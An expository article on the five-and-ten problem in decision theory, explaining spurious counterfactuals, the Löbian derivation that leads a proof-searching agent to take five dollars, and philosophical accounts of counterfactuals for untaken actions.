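# The Five-and-Ten Problem: Reasoning About Actions One Will Not Take

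## What is the five-and-ten problem?

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Obviously it should take the ten. But if the agent can work out its own choice in advance, it has trouble answering the question "what would happen if I took the other bill?", and some reasonable-looking ways of answering lead it to take the five.

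To take the ten because it is worth more, an agent has to compare what follows from taking the ten with what follows from taking the five, even though it will only do one of these. People choosing between two bills don't notice any difficulty, presumably because they don't first deduce their choice from a complete description of their own brains. A program that can read its own source code might do that. If it deduces that it will take the ten, "I take the five" may be as impossible as "7 is even", and it isn't clear what would be true if 7 were even. Claims about what would follow if a computation returned something other than what it does return are called logical counterfactuals.

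### The argument in words

The puzzle is often presented as a short piece of bad reasoning, as in *5-and-10*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early work appeared. An agent knows that it always chooses the most money. It reasons that if it takes the $5, the $5 must be worth more than the $10, and concludes that it should take the $5.

This reasoning is obviously wrong, but explaining why takes some care. Gary Drescher, who wrote the book *Good and Real*, tried to explain the error in an August 2009 comment on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). In his example, an agent chooses among numbered actions, and action *i* has utility *i* (utility measures how much the agent values an outcome). The agent correctly values action 7 at 7. It then considers action 6 and reasons, "I maximise utility, and I already know of an action worth 7, so if I choose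 action 6, it must be worth at least 7." This conclusion is false because action 6 is worth 6.

Drescher's diagnosis was that the agent reaches a contradiction because it has supposed something false. To reason about the supposition, it has to give up one of the things it knows. If it gives up "action 6 is worth 6", it concludes that action 6 is worth at least 7. If it instead gives up "I maximise utility", it keeps the right value and avoids that contradiction. People would give up the second without thinking about it, but logic alone doesn't determine which to give up, so a decision procedure needs an explicit rule.

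### The choice as two programs

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, replace the story with two short programs, an agent A and a universe U. Lightly paraphrased, they are:

```
U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5,  return 5

A():  for a limited time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
          (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
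      if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
      otherwise return 10
```

U pays whatever A returns. A searches for a proof that assigns a payoff to each action. If it finds one in which the five pays more, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Quining, a standard trick that lets a program contain a description of its own text, allows each program to refer to the other's source code and A to refer to its own.

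Neither program takes any input, so once the code is written, A() and U() are fixed numbers, just as 2 + 2 is. A reader of the two listings can imagine swapping in a different agent and seeing what U returns, but that reader has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the task. A has to reason from within the calculation.

If A searches for long enough, it finds a proof in favour of the five and returns 5, even though U plainly gives ten for choosing the ten.

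### What self-knowledge does to the untaken action

The trouble takes one form in probability theory and another in logic. The usual way to value an action with probabilities is by conditional expectation, the average utility over the cases in which the agent takes that action. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(B and A) divided by P(A). Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the ten. Then P(takes the five) is 0, so P(gets $5 and takes the five) is also 0, and the probability of getting $5 given that it takes the five comes out as

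P(gets $5 | takes the five) = 0 / 0,

which has no value. The agent can't compare the bills because it has no number for one of them.

Standard Bayesian theory makes this hard to avoid because it idealises agents as logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical consequence of their beliefs. An agent that knows its own source code therefore knows what that code returns. Dropping the idealisation helps only somewhat, since an agent with ordinary limits can still work out what it is about to do.

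Logic has the opposite defect because it gives too many answers. The "if P then Q" of formal logic, the material conditional, is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. If A returns 5, then "if A returns 10, U returns 10" and "if A returns 10, U returns 0" are both true. Slepnev and Nesov write in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) that, in a deterministic universe, it is true that choosing a different action would have caused Santa to appear.

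It matters whether a spurious argument makes an action look good or bad. The LessWrong entry describes an agent that reasons that it will never take the $5, so "I take the $5" is false, so taking the $5 implies any utility it likes, so it should take the $5. An agent with a reliable proof system can't complete this reasoning. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, explained why in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). If his agent could derive a contradiction from the supposition that it takes some action, it could also prove that the action brings an enormous payoff. It would then take the action, and its axioms would have proved something false.

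Nothing similar rules out absurdly *low* values for the untaken action. An agent that thinks it would get nothing from taking the ten doesn't take it, which makes "if I take the ten, I get nothing" true. A commenter under Slepnev's post gave an example in which the agent works with probabilities of logical statements. A world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent is 99% sure of two conditionals, that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are true, the second because that is what happened and the first because the agent didn't take action 1. The commenter had once hoped to identify good probability functions by penalising any that put weight on false statements, but this one would pass that test.

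Claims like the first of those conditionals are spurious counterfactuals. They are true only because the agent does not take the action, and they give no information about what would happen if it did.

### The logic the problem relies on

Showing that a particular agent is misled in this way, and not just that an agent could be, requires a few notions from mathematical logic. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter from a logic course, covers them in detail.

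Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4. Because numbers can encode strings of symbols, PA also proves facts about programs, such as that a program written to add 2 and 2 halts and returns 4. Proofs are strings of symbols too, so arithmetical statements can describe what PA can prove. The notation □P stands for the statement that a proof of P exists in PA. For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is the true statement that some number encodes a proof of 2 + 2 = 4.

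A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as both 2 + 2 = 4 and its denial. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger property. For example, suppose PA is sound, and add to it the false axiom that PA proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot refute the new axiom. The enlarged system is therefore consistent but unsound.

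Löb's theorem concerns what a system can prove about its own reliability. One might expect PA to prove "if P is provable, then P" for every sentence P, given that its proofs are in fact trustworthy. It doesn't. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

So PA can prove "if P is provable in PA, then P" only when it can prove P. For example, if PA could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in PA, then 0 = 1", it could prove 0 = 1.

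Löb's theorem also settles a question Leon Henkin raised in 1952. One can construct a sentence H that PA proves equivalent to the statement that H is provable in PA. This equivalence does not immediately show whether H is provable and true or unprovable and false. One direction of it is □H → H, and since PA proves this, PA also proves H by Löb's theorem.

A's situation is similar. If A finds a proof of the sentence "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0", A returns 5, which makes the sentence true. The next section goes through the derivation, which applies Löb's theorem to this implication.

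The formal argument differs from the verbal one. The verbal argument uses the premise "I maximise money" and ends with a falsehood about what two bills are worth. The program A contains no such premise, and both halves of the sentence it proves are true once A has returned 5. Finding the mistake in the verbal argument therefore doesn't identify anything wrong with the formal one. The theorem applies to particular programs, not to agents in general. As the LessWrong entry notes, whether an algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it is allowed to deduce about itself.

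### Where the problem came from

Newcomb's problem is the main reason to build an agent that values its actions by material conditionals. In this problem, a very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so taking both always seems to bring an extra $1,000. Yet agents who take only the second box get the $1,000,000.

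Slepnev's 2010 post, which began as an email to the decision-theory-workshop mailing list, treated Newcomb's problem as a program. The world runs the agent's code once to fill the boxes and again to determine its choice. Two conditionals can be proved from the world's code without examining how the agent works: taking one box implies $1,000,000, and taking both implies $1,000. An agent that searches for proofs of such conditionals and picks the largest payoff takes one box. Slepnev credited the underlying ideas to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai, whose updateless decision theory (UDT) has an agent follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything. He hoped such results might one day remove the need for a separate theory of counterfactuals.

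The commenter with the 1,000-and-5 example saw that Slepnev's argument establishes only the conditional about the action actually taken, but doubted that this could hurt an agent that relied on proofs alone. By December 2011 Slepnev and Nesov were treating it as a serious problem. They wrote that an agent that searches for proofs without a length limit might find a "silly" counterfactual before the "serious" one and then make it true by acting on it, and they couldn't say exactly what separates the two kinds. One reader suggested that a conditional is silly if the easiest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part. Slepnev replied that people on the mailing list had already considered this, and that he could defeat the test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Slepnev and Nesov's own remedy was a "chicken rule", under which the agent immediately takes any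 action it proves it will not take.

Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits*, published on 20 March 2012, presented the choice between 5 and 10 as a bare program. Five days later he published the first formal example of the failure, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. He credited Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger, and Nesov and another forum member, orthonormal, with asking for a formal version. In his example, the agent does not look for proofs itself. A separate program gives it one, and if the proof is valid and shows some action to be best, the agent takes that action. The separate program is malicious and searches only for a proof that the five-dollar action is best. By Löb's theorem, it finds one. The agent checks the proof, which is valid, and collects 5.

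The name was in use by December 2013, when Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* traced the problem to comparing actions. An agent that acts as soon as it proves that some action reaches a fixed goal avoids the problem, because it relies only on the conditional about the action it takes. An agent that takes a fallback option unless it proves that another option is better is vulnerable, because it must also prove something about the fallback. Demski and Garrabrant's agent A is of the second type, with the ten as its fallback.

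"Embedded Agency," a 2019 survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, uses the puzzle as its central example of why agents that are part of the world they reason about have difficulty with counterfactuals. The puzzle interested them because the confusion arises even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum. A person who knows she will take the $10 may also say something absurd about taking the $5, such as "I'd have to be blind", but this does her no harm because she still takes the better bill. The formal agent can instead take the $5, know that it is taking it, and hold its absurd belief about the $10.

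## Why does an agent that searches for proofs take the five dollars?

Demski and Garrabrant's agent A takes the five because it finds a valid proof that taking the five pays more. The code below includes the limit on A's search, which makes it easier to see how such a proof can exist. In the code, k is the length in characters of the longest proof A will look at, and x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.

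```
A():  for every string of at most k characters:
          if the string is a valid proof of
              (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
          for some x and y with x > y, return 5
      return 10
```

U pays whatever A returns, as before. Three pairs have x greater than y, but two of them give the five a payoff of 10. If A found a proof of either, it would return 5 and get 5, so PA would have proved something false. That leaves x = 5 and y = 0. Call this sentence P:

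P = (A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)

The second half is a material conditional, so it is false only if A returns 10, which happens only if A's search fails. It looks wrong because U pays 10 to an agent that returns 10.

### The derivation

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then A finds a proof of P, unless it first finds a proof of another sentence with x > y. **This step needs A to find any proof that exists.**
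3. Either way A returns 5, because that is what its code does on finding such a proof.
4. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
5. Since A returns 5, it does not return 10. The "if" part of the second half is false, so the second half is true.
6. So if PA proves P, then P is true. The reasoning so far uses only the text of the two programs and some elementary arithmetic, so PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves □P → P.
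7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. A finds a proof of P and returns 5, and U pays 5.

PA also proves "if A returns 10, U returns 10", which follows directly from U's code. This doesn't contradict P. If A's returning 10 implies that U returns both 10 and 0, then A does not return 10, which is true. Both conditionals are available to A, but its code acts on the pair that favours taking the five dollars.

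PA proves □P → P here for one particular sentence P, and the proof uses A's code without assuming in general that whatever PA proves is true. A reader of *pitfalls with proofs*, a LessWrong post about the same kind of failure, objected that by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a system that proves □P → P must be inconsistent. That would be right about a system that proved it for every sentence P.

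Step 7 is where most people's intuition gives out, so it is worth seeing how PA gets from □P → P to P. The standard proof uses three facts about provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* calls the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb conditions:

- If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
- PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). In words, if a conditional and its "if" part are both provable, so is its "then" part.
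- PA proves □X → □□X.

Now construct a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose, inside PA, that S is provable. By the first two conditions, "if S is provable, then P" is also provable. By the third, it is provable that S is provable. Together, these imply that P is provable, and since PA already proves □P → P, P follows. So PA proves that if S is provable, then P. This statement is equivalent to S, so PA proves S. PA therefore also proves □S, and from □S and S it proves P.

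Only steps 1 to 5 are specific to the five-and-ten problem, and they need A's source code. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observed that a proof system without A's code among its axioms can't derive □P → P, which the argument needs. But the commenter thought that leaving out the code solved the problem only by restoring a barrier between the agent and the rest of the world.

### Does Löb's theorem apply to a finite search?

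Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of P exists but puts no limit on its length, and A searches only proofs of up to k characters. If every proof of P is longer than that, A finds none and takes the ten, so step 2 is false.

Some readers raised the same worry about earlier results on programs that reason about each other. According to MIRI, the research institute where Demski and Garrabrant wrote their survey, they objected to methods that relied on infinite resources and doubted that all the results would hold in finite computations. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, answered with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, first in a report (Critch, 2016) and then in a journal article, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019).

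Write □ₙX for "X has a proof of at most n characters". Critch's theorem deals with a whole family of sentences p(k), one for each number k. Suppose a proof system proves, for all k above some starting point, that

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where f(k) is the permitted proof length. Then there is a threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for every k above k̂.

The theorem requires the function f to be computable and increasing, and to grow faster than the logarithm of k. The system must also handle proofs efficiently. For instance, it must be able to write the number k in roughly log k characters, and to prove that a proof of moderate length exists without needing an enormous second proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) lists four such efficiency assumptions and weakens one to a polynomial bound.

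For each limit k, there is a version of A and a corresponding sentence P(k). If P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, that version finds it, because it checks every string up to that length. It then returns 5, which makes P(k) true. The permitted proof length is k, which grows much faster than log k, so the theorem applies and the system proves P(k) for every k above some k̂.

The proof must also fit within A's limit. The system proves the general statement "P(k) for all k above k̂" with a single proof of some fixed length. Deriving the case for one particular k adds only about as many characters as it takes to write k down. For large enough k, the total length is less than k, so A finds the proof. An A with a very small limit takes the ten by default, so raising the limit can make the agent worse off.

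The reply to the objection is that a finite search can be long enough for A to fail, but nobody seems to know how long that is. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) lists as an open question how many symbols the shortest proof of P can need, given a proof of □P → P with a certain number of symbols. He writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn this kind of argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Even one of the growth conditions in Critch's theorem still needs checking inside a specific proof system. Duclaux and colleagues have since specified a concrete system and formalised part of the theory in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. Where an outcome depends on an unsettled question about proof length, their theorem includes that dependence.

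### Why the five and not the ten?

The Löbian argument that produces a proof favouring the five does not work for the ten. Consider the mirror image of P, "if A returns 5, U returns 0, and if A returns 10, U returns 10". For the argument to work, A would have to return 10 if PA proved this sentence. But A's code does nothing on finding such a proof, because y is greater than x. It keeps searching, and returns 10 only if it never finds a proof in favour of the five.

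To conclude that A returns 10, PA would therefore have to prove that the search finds no such proof. PA can't do this if the search is unlimited, because an inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that any statement is unprovable amounts to proving consistency. If the search is limited to proofs of k characters, the obvious method is to check every string up to that length, but this makes a proof far longer than k. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post on programs that search for proofs about each other, gives the same explanation for a similar asymmetry: the system can't rule out that it will find a contradiction.

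Löb's theorem can therefore lead A to take the action that its code ties to finding a proof, but not the default action. If the two bills were swapped in A's code, so that a suitable proof led to the ten and the five was the default, A would take the ten. Swapping them doesn't solve the problem, because a designer who knew which action to make the default wouldn't need the agent.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that making the ten the default was a slight cheat. They then consider an agent with no default action, which searches for any proof of what the two bills lead to and takes the better one. Its choice depends on the order in which it checks proofs. If it checks short ones first, it takes the ten, because it needs only a few lines to prove that U returns 5 for the five and 10 for the ten. The spurious proof is longer, since it has to reason about the agent's own search and then apply Löb's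 theorem.

### Would the agent find that proof first?

The LessWrong thread *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* discusses the role of order. The poster objected to the line of the derivation that corresponds to steps 2 and 3 above, the claim that if P is provable then the agent returns 5. The poster considered two readings of this claim and thought neither worked.

On one reading, the agent acts on the first proof it finds about which bill is better. Then a proof of P can exist without the agent acting on it, because the search might reach a proof in favour of the ten first. To establish the claim, the agent would have to prove that this doesn't happen. The natural way to do that is to prove that a provable sentence never has a shorter disproof, but the agent can't prove this.

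On the other reading, the agent looks only for a proof of P. The claim is then correct, but the poster thought the result uninteresting because somebody has hard-coded the agent to look for a proof of one arbitrary sentence. The agent either returns 5 or runs forever, so it can never get the ten.

A matches neither description, so the derivation works for A. It acts only on proofs with x greater than y, so an earlier proof in favour of the ten can't stop it. Its code contains no special case for P and doesn't force it to take the five, since A returns 10 whenever the search fails.

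The poster has a point about the agent with no favoured action. Step 2 is the claim that A finds the proof if there is one, but for this other agent PA would have to prove that it finds the proof *before any contrary one*. That isn't hard if the agent takes the candidate sentences one at a time, searching up to its limit for a proof of each before moving to the next, and P is first on its list. No contrary proof can then come before the proof of P, and the derivation works as before. But the poster's six-line version doesn't cover every agent that compares actions by proof.

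The one substantial reply in the thread mostly didn't address this step. The commenter argued that the heart of the problem is what the agent would have to be thinking in a world where it takes the five, rather than any particular formalisation. The commenter also asked which algorithm the poster was testing, and noted that proving "A returns 5" is different from returning 5, since a program might be written to return 10 on finding that proof. The poster answered that the Löbian step was the whole point of the question. But the commenter was right to ask about the algorithm, because whether the step holds depends on it.

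### Slepnev's example: a valid proof from a bad source

The poster's second reading, a search hard-coded for one sentence, is close to Slepnev's example of March 2012. In that example, a separate program contains the hard-coded search and gives the agent a proof to check, so the agent itself looks sensible.

His first attempt at writing this down failed. The proof had to discuss what the agent does when given that very proof, and a proof can't be long enough to contain statements about itself in full. So he introduced a program Q that generates the proof, which lets the proof refer to "the output of Q". Lightly paraphrased:

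```
U():   if A(Q()) = 1, return 5
       otherwise return 10

A(p):  if p is a valid proof that, for some action a and payoff u,
           A(Q()) = a → U() = u   and   A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u
       return a
       otherwise choose by other means

Q():   go through all proofs until one of them proves X, and return it
```

Action 1 is taking the five-dollar bill. X is the sentence "if A(Q()) is 1, then U returns 5, and if A(Q()) is anything else, then U returns at most 5".

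Suppose X is provable. Q searches through all proofs for a proof of X and nothing else, so it finds one and returns it. A checks the proof, which is valid and shows that action 1 is best, so A returns 1. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is true because its "if" part is false. PA can prove all this from the code, so it proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore halts, and A takes the five dollars.

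The proof A received was valid. Slepnev concluded that an agent of this kind can't use just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because the choice of which valid argument to supply is enough to make the agent take arbitrary actions.

He thought the same thing could happen by accident, without a malicious Q. If the "otherwise" branch of U runs a long and complicated computation just before it returns 10, the proof that the ten is better has to follow that computation and gets much longer. The spurious proof hardly changes, because it only has to show that the program never enters that branch. A proof searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs, which is an innocent design decision, may then find the spurious proof first.

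Slepnev also considered a variant in which the complicated branch returns 0 instead of 10. The agent might then take the five because of the same spurious proof, and the five would be correct. A correct choice therefore doesn't establish that the agent's reasoning was sound.

Demski and Garrabrant use this effect to bring the problem back for the agent that searches short proofs first. They replace U with a program that provably does the same thing but is harder to predict, and claim that the shortest proof will bypass the complicated part and be spurious. They give no derivation, and the forum poster's question applies here too. Complicating U makes the genuine proof come later in the search, but PA still has to rule out any proof in favour of the ten that comes before the spurious one. Search order matters enough here that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen later proved a theorem about agents that know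 their own search order.

### Couldn't the agent just ignore the proof?

*pitfalls with proofs* discusses the objection that a sensible agent would disregard a proof that ten dollars is worth nothing to it. Its example is a robot called Rob, who follows a simpler rule than A: he takes any action that someone proves he will take. So if there is a proof that Rob takes the five, he takes the five, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

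One commenter found the idea of disobeying the proof incoherent, because Rob will take the action if the proof is valid, and there is nothing to obey if it isn't. The reply was that the argument depends on what Rob *would* do on receiving such a proof, whether or not he ever receives one, because Löb's theorem works from that hypothetical. The reply is correct. If Rob's code made him ignore such proofs, PA couldn't derive "if it is provable that Rob takes the five, then he takes the five" from his code, so the argument would not produce the proof. An agent that would disregard the proof is therefore a different program from the one that fails, and several of the proposed repairs consist of writing such a program.

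As stated, Rob's rule would also let the same reasoning prove that he takes the ten, and PA can't prove both unless it is inconsistent. So Rob's code has to specify which proof he acts on, perhaps the first one he finds or the first one somebody shows him. But then "if it is provable that Rob takes this action, he takes it" can't be provable for both bills. The order of the search therefore matters here, as it did in the forum thread.

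### Is the material conditional to blame?

Step 5 depends on the fact that, in formal logic, "If A returns 10, U returns 0" is true merely because A doesn't return 10. No one would use the English phrase "would get nothing" in that way, so perhaps the problem only shows that the material conditional is a poor substitute for "would".

Chris Leong, a LessWrong contributor, argued in the discussion headed *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* that spurious counterfactuals arise because people used the logical "if" as a hack for the counterfactual "if", so that they could reuse existing proof systems. He was impressed by how well the hack works and unsurprised that it breaks down somewhere. He thought almost any other approach should avoid the problem. If avoiding it is easy, he concluded, a new formalism gets little credit for doing so, and its designers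 should support it with philosophical arguments instead.

The designer of the linear-logic framework under discussion replied that the trouble isn't confined to logic. Evidential decision theory values actions by conditional expectation and doesn't use material conditionals. Yet an agent that follows it could be certain of taking the $5, which would leave its expected value for taking the $10 undefined. Causal decision theory, which asks what would happen if one intervened on the action and left its causes alone, does give the $10 a value. But it does so by imagining something physically impossible, which creates other problems. Suppose a demon searches the universe for violations of physics and destroys everything if it finds one. The demon never acts, so it shouldn't affect the choice. But in the imagined case, the agent breaks physical law by choosing differently, so the demon would destroy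 everything.

Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had realised, but he still thought it was hard only for particular vulnerable systems.

A related complaint is that A isn't really a maximiser. Its code makes it return 5 under certain conditions, and those conditions hold, so in a sense nothing has gone wrong. But an agent inside the world has no table of actions and scores from which to pick the highest. It has to work out the scores, and A's way of doing so looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't heard of spurious proofs. People once seriously proposed something like it, and a programmer could write it again by accident.

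Leong is right that the Löbian derivation needs the material conditional, since step 5 fails without it. But a more general pattern, described by Demski and Garrabrant, remains. An agent's method for evaluating untaken actions wrongly marks one of them as bad, so the agent doesn't take it and may never see anything that would correct the mistake. A better conditional would have to give the agent reasonable values for actions it knows it won't take. Leong's own argument implies that getting the ten dollars in this problem is only weak evidence that a proposal does so.

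## What should a good account of untaken actions satisfy?

The standard philosophical theory of "would", developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis around 1970, does no better than the material conditional when a program can't take the action in question. As *Special-science counterfactuals* (List, 2022) describes the theory, "if P had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true if Q holds in all the nearest possible worlds where P holds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the nearest ones are those most like the actual world.

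The Stalnaker-Lewis theory handles ordinary suppositions much better than the material conditional does. If a glass never fell, the material conditional makes both "if it fell, it broke" and "if it fell, it turned into a bird" true. On the Stalnaker-Lewis theory, only the first is true, because the glass breaks in the nearest worlds where it falls.

Now suppose that A returns 5. A takes no input, so "A returns 10" is false in every possible world. Any claim about all the worlds where A returns 10 is therefore trivially true, including both "if A had returned 10, U would have returned 10" and "if A had returned 10, U would have returned 0". An agent can't rank its actions with a theory that makes every claim about an untaken action's payoff true.

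Determinism raises a similar worry about people's choices, even though they seem easier to vary than a program's output. If the past and the laws of nature fix every event, nobody could have taken the other bill. Lewis suggested that the nearest worlds where someone chooses differently contain a "small miracle", a local breach of the laws. Such a miracle could make A's hardware display a 10, but it couldn't make the program return 10, any more than it could make 7 even. If a predictor ran the same program, its copy would still return 5.

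### Can an impossible supposition have definite consequences?

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. In 1997 Daniel Nolan argued that some counterpossibles are false, and he added impossible worlds to the possible ones to account for this. His best-known example concerns Thomas Hobbes, who thought he had squared the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible. It sounds true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and it sounds false that they would have. On Nolan's theory, the nearest worlds in which Hobbes succeeds are otherwise much like ours.

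This allows the right answer about the two bills, but only if the world in which A returns 10 and U pays 10 is nearer than the one in which A returns 10 and U pays 0. Both worlds contain a contradiction, and Nolan's theory doesn't include a measure of nearness that a program could compute.

Timothy Williamson argues that all counterpossibles are true. He thinks people call some of them false because they follow a rule of thumb, rejecting "if P, then not Q" once they accept "if P, then Q". The rule is reliable only when P is possible. Proofs by contradiction support his view. If there were a largest prime p, then p! + 1 (the product of the whole numbers up to p, plus one) would be prime, since no prime up to p divides it. It would also not be prime, since it is larger than p. A mathematician asserts both conditionals in proving that there is no largest prime.

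Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, gives a pair of conditionals that are harder to explain away. The validity problem is to determine whether a formula of logic is true under every interpretation, and the halting problem is to determine whether a program ever stops. No algorithm can solve either. Jenny argues that it is true that if the validity problem were algorithmically decidable, the halting problem would be too, but false that arithmetical truth would then also be decidable. Each judgement is backed by a theorem. A machine with a black box that answers validity questions can solve the halting problem, but no such machine can determine which statements of arithmetic are true.

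A defender of triviality can answer that the theorems about black boxes fully explain Jenny's example. That may be right about English, but a theory of the word "would" doesn't give the agent the ranking of actions it needs. The example works because mathematicians can replace the impossible question with a well-defined one, but there is no agreed replacement for "what if A returned 10?"

*Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* suggests that when a counterpossible isn't trivially true, people read it epistemically, as a claim about knowledge or evidence rather than about how the world would have been. This reading is closer to the agent's situation, and two of the accounts discussed below also start from what the agent believes.

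### Eight demands

Decision theorists have mostly asked instead what an account of untaken actions should achieve. In the table, V(a) is the utility that the account assigns to "what I would get if I did a".

| Demand | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| A value for every action | V(a) is a single number for every available action a, even if the agent is certain not to do a |
| Agreement with the facts | If X would happen if the agent did a, and the agent does a, then X happens |
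| Success in fair problems | If payoffs depend only on what the agent does, the action with the highest V is the one that pays most |
| Invariance under rewriting | If two universes provably pay the same for each action, V is the same in both |
| Respect for proof | If the agent has proved "if I do a, I get u", then V(a) = u |
| Agreement with conditional expectations | V(a) is the average utility over the cases in which the agent does a, whenever a has positive probability |
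| Learnability | With enough experience, V(a) approaches what a really pays |
| Stability | By the agent's own V, deleting or changing its decision rule looks no better than keeping it |

Conditional expectation fails the first demand because an agent certain of taking the ten has to divide by zero to value the five. Demski discusses a way around this in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). Some philosophers treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, partly so that they can condition on events of probability zero. The agent can then have V(five) = 5, but it can also have V(five) = −1,000, and the first demand doesn't determine which to use.

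Demski writes the second demand as an axiom, C(A|B) & B → A, where C(A|B) means that A would be the case if B were. Suppose an agent believes that it would get nothing by taking the ten. If it takes the ten and gets $10, then by the axiom the agent must give up the belief. If it takes the five instead, the axiom doesn't rule out the belief, so a spurious counterfactual satisfies this demand for as long as the agent acts on it. The axiom does guarantee that the agent can test the belief, because it can make B true by taking the ten.

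#### Fair problems

No decision procedure can get the most in every conceivable problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that a problem could simply reward agents for using a rival theory. The third demand therefore covers only fair problems. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, has a formal definition of what he calls a "behavioral" universe. Write A(U) for the action that agent A takes in universe U, and U(A) for the payoff. The universe is behavioral if, for all agents A and B,

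A(U) = B(U) implies U(A) = U(B).

The choice between two bills meets this condition, so we can't excuse an agent that takes the five by calling the problem unfair. Slepnev's program version of Newcomb's problem also meets it, since every agent that takes one box gets the same $1,000,000.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post, gives an obvious example of an unfair problem, one that rewards agents who pick the first option in alphabetical order on principle and punishes everyone else. It also gives a borderline example, in which the payoff depends on whether a program outputs A or B and on whether it runs for a short or a long time. This violates Benson-Tilsen's condition, because two programs with the same output can get different payoffs. The post still counts the problem as fair in a limited sense, because a program can win whatever the payoffs are if it quickly calculates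 all four and then either stops or keeps running, whichever gives the higher payoff. If the program also has to check its calculations or handle other problems, it may no longer be able to finish in a short time.

Success in one fair problem is a weak test of V. An agent that takes the ten because it wrongly thinks taking the five would cost it a million dollars still succeeds. V is a meaningful requirement only when applied across many problems, including ones with the payoffs reversed.

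Fairness also suggests a shortcut for valuing actions. Benson-Tilsen observes that in a behavioral universe, an agent could find out what U returns for other policies that take each action, which gives 5 for the five and 10 for the ten. He doesn't use this shortcut because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction, and those agents have to reason about what follows from their own output.

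#### Rewriting the universe

The fourth demand, usually left implicit, is that an agent's answer should stay the same when U is rewritten. In the examples from Slepnev and from Demski and Garrabrant, a more complicated version of U leads a proof-searching agent to find the spurious proof first. This counts against the agent only if we accept that demand.

The hard part is defining "the same universe". Suppose A returns 10, and let W be a program that returns 10 if A returns 10 and 1,000 if A returns 5. U and W both return 10, and PA can prove this by working through A's code. If equal outputs were enough, V(five) would have to be the same in both universes, although taking the five yields 5 in U and 1,000 in W. Two universes should therefore count as the same only if they agree for each possible action, with A's output left open. Stating this condition requires marking where A's output enters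 each program, which is a large part of what the agent was trying to work out.

#### Proof, learning and stability

The version of respect for proof in the table applies to both beliefs and counterfactuals, and applying it to counterfactuals causes A's problem. A weaker version requires only that the agent give probability 1 to what it has proved and probability 0 to what it has refuted. Demski wants a solution that satisfies this weaker version, although he admits that he can't name a decision problem in which an agent does badly just by violating it.

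Learnability matters when the agent faces the two bills repeatedly. If it starts with V(ten) = 0, it should end with V(ten) = 10. Demski wants the agent to experiment when it expects the information to be worth the cost. He doesn't want to force it to try everything, because it would eventually press even a button that destroys the world. So his agent learns what the ten is worth if it suspects its estimate is wrong and thinks the test is safe, but not if it is convinced that the ten is poisoned. He says any theorem about such learning must assume that there are no traps of this kind, or at least that the agent thinks there aren't.

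Benson-Tilsen questions whether the chicken rule, Slepnev and Nesov's remedy, is stable. He says it isn't clear whether an agent would delete the rule from its source code if it could. Even if the rule would get the agent the ten, it is of little use if the agent removes it before choosing.

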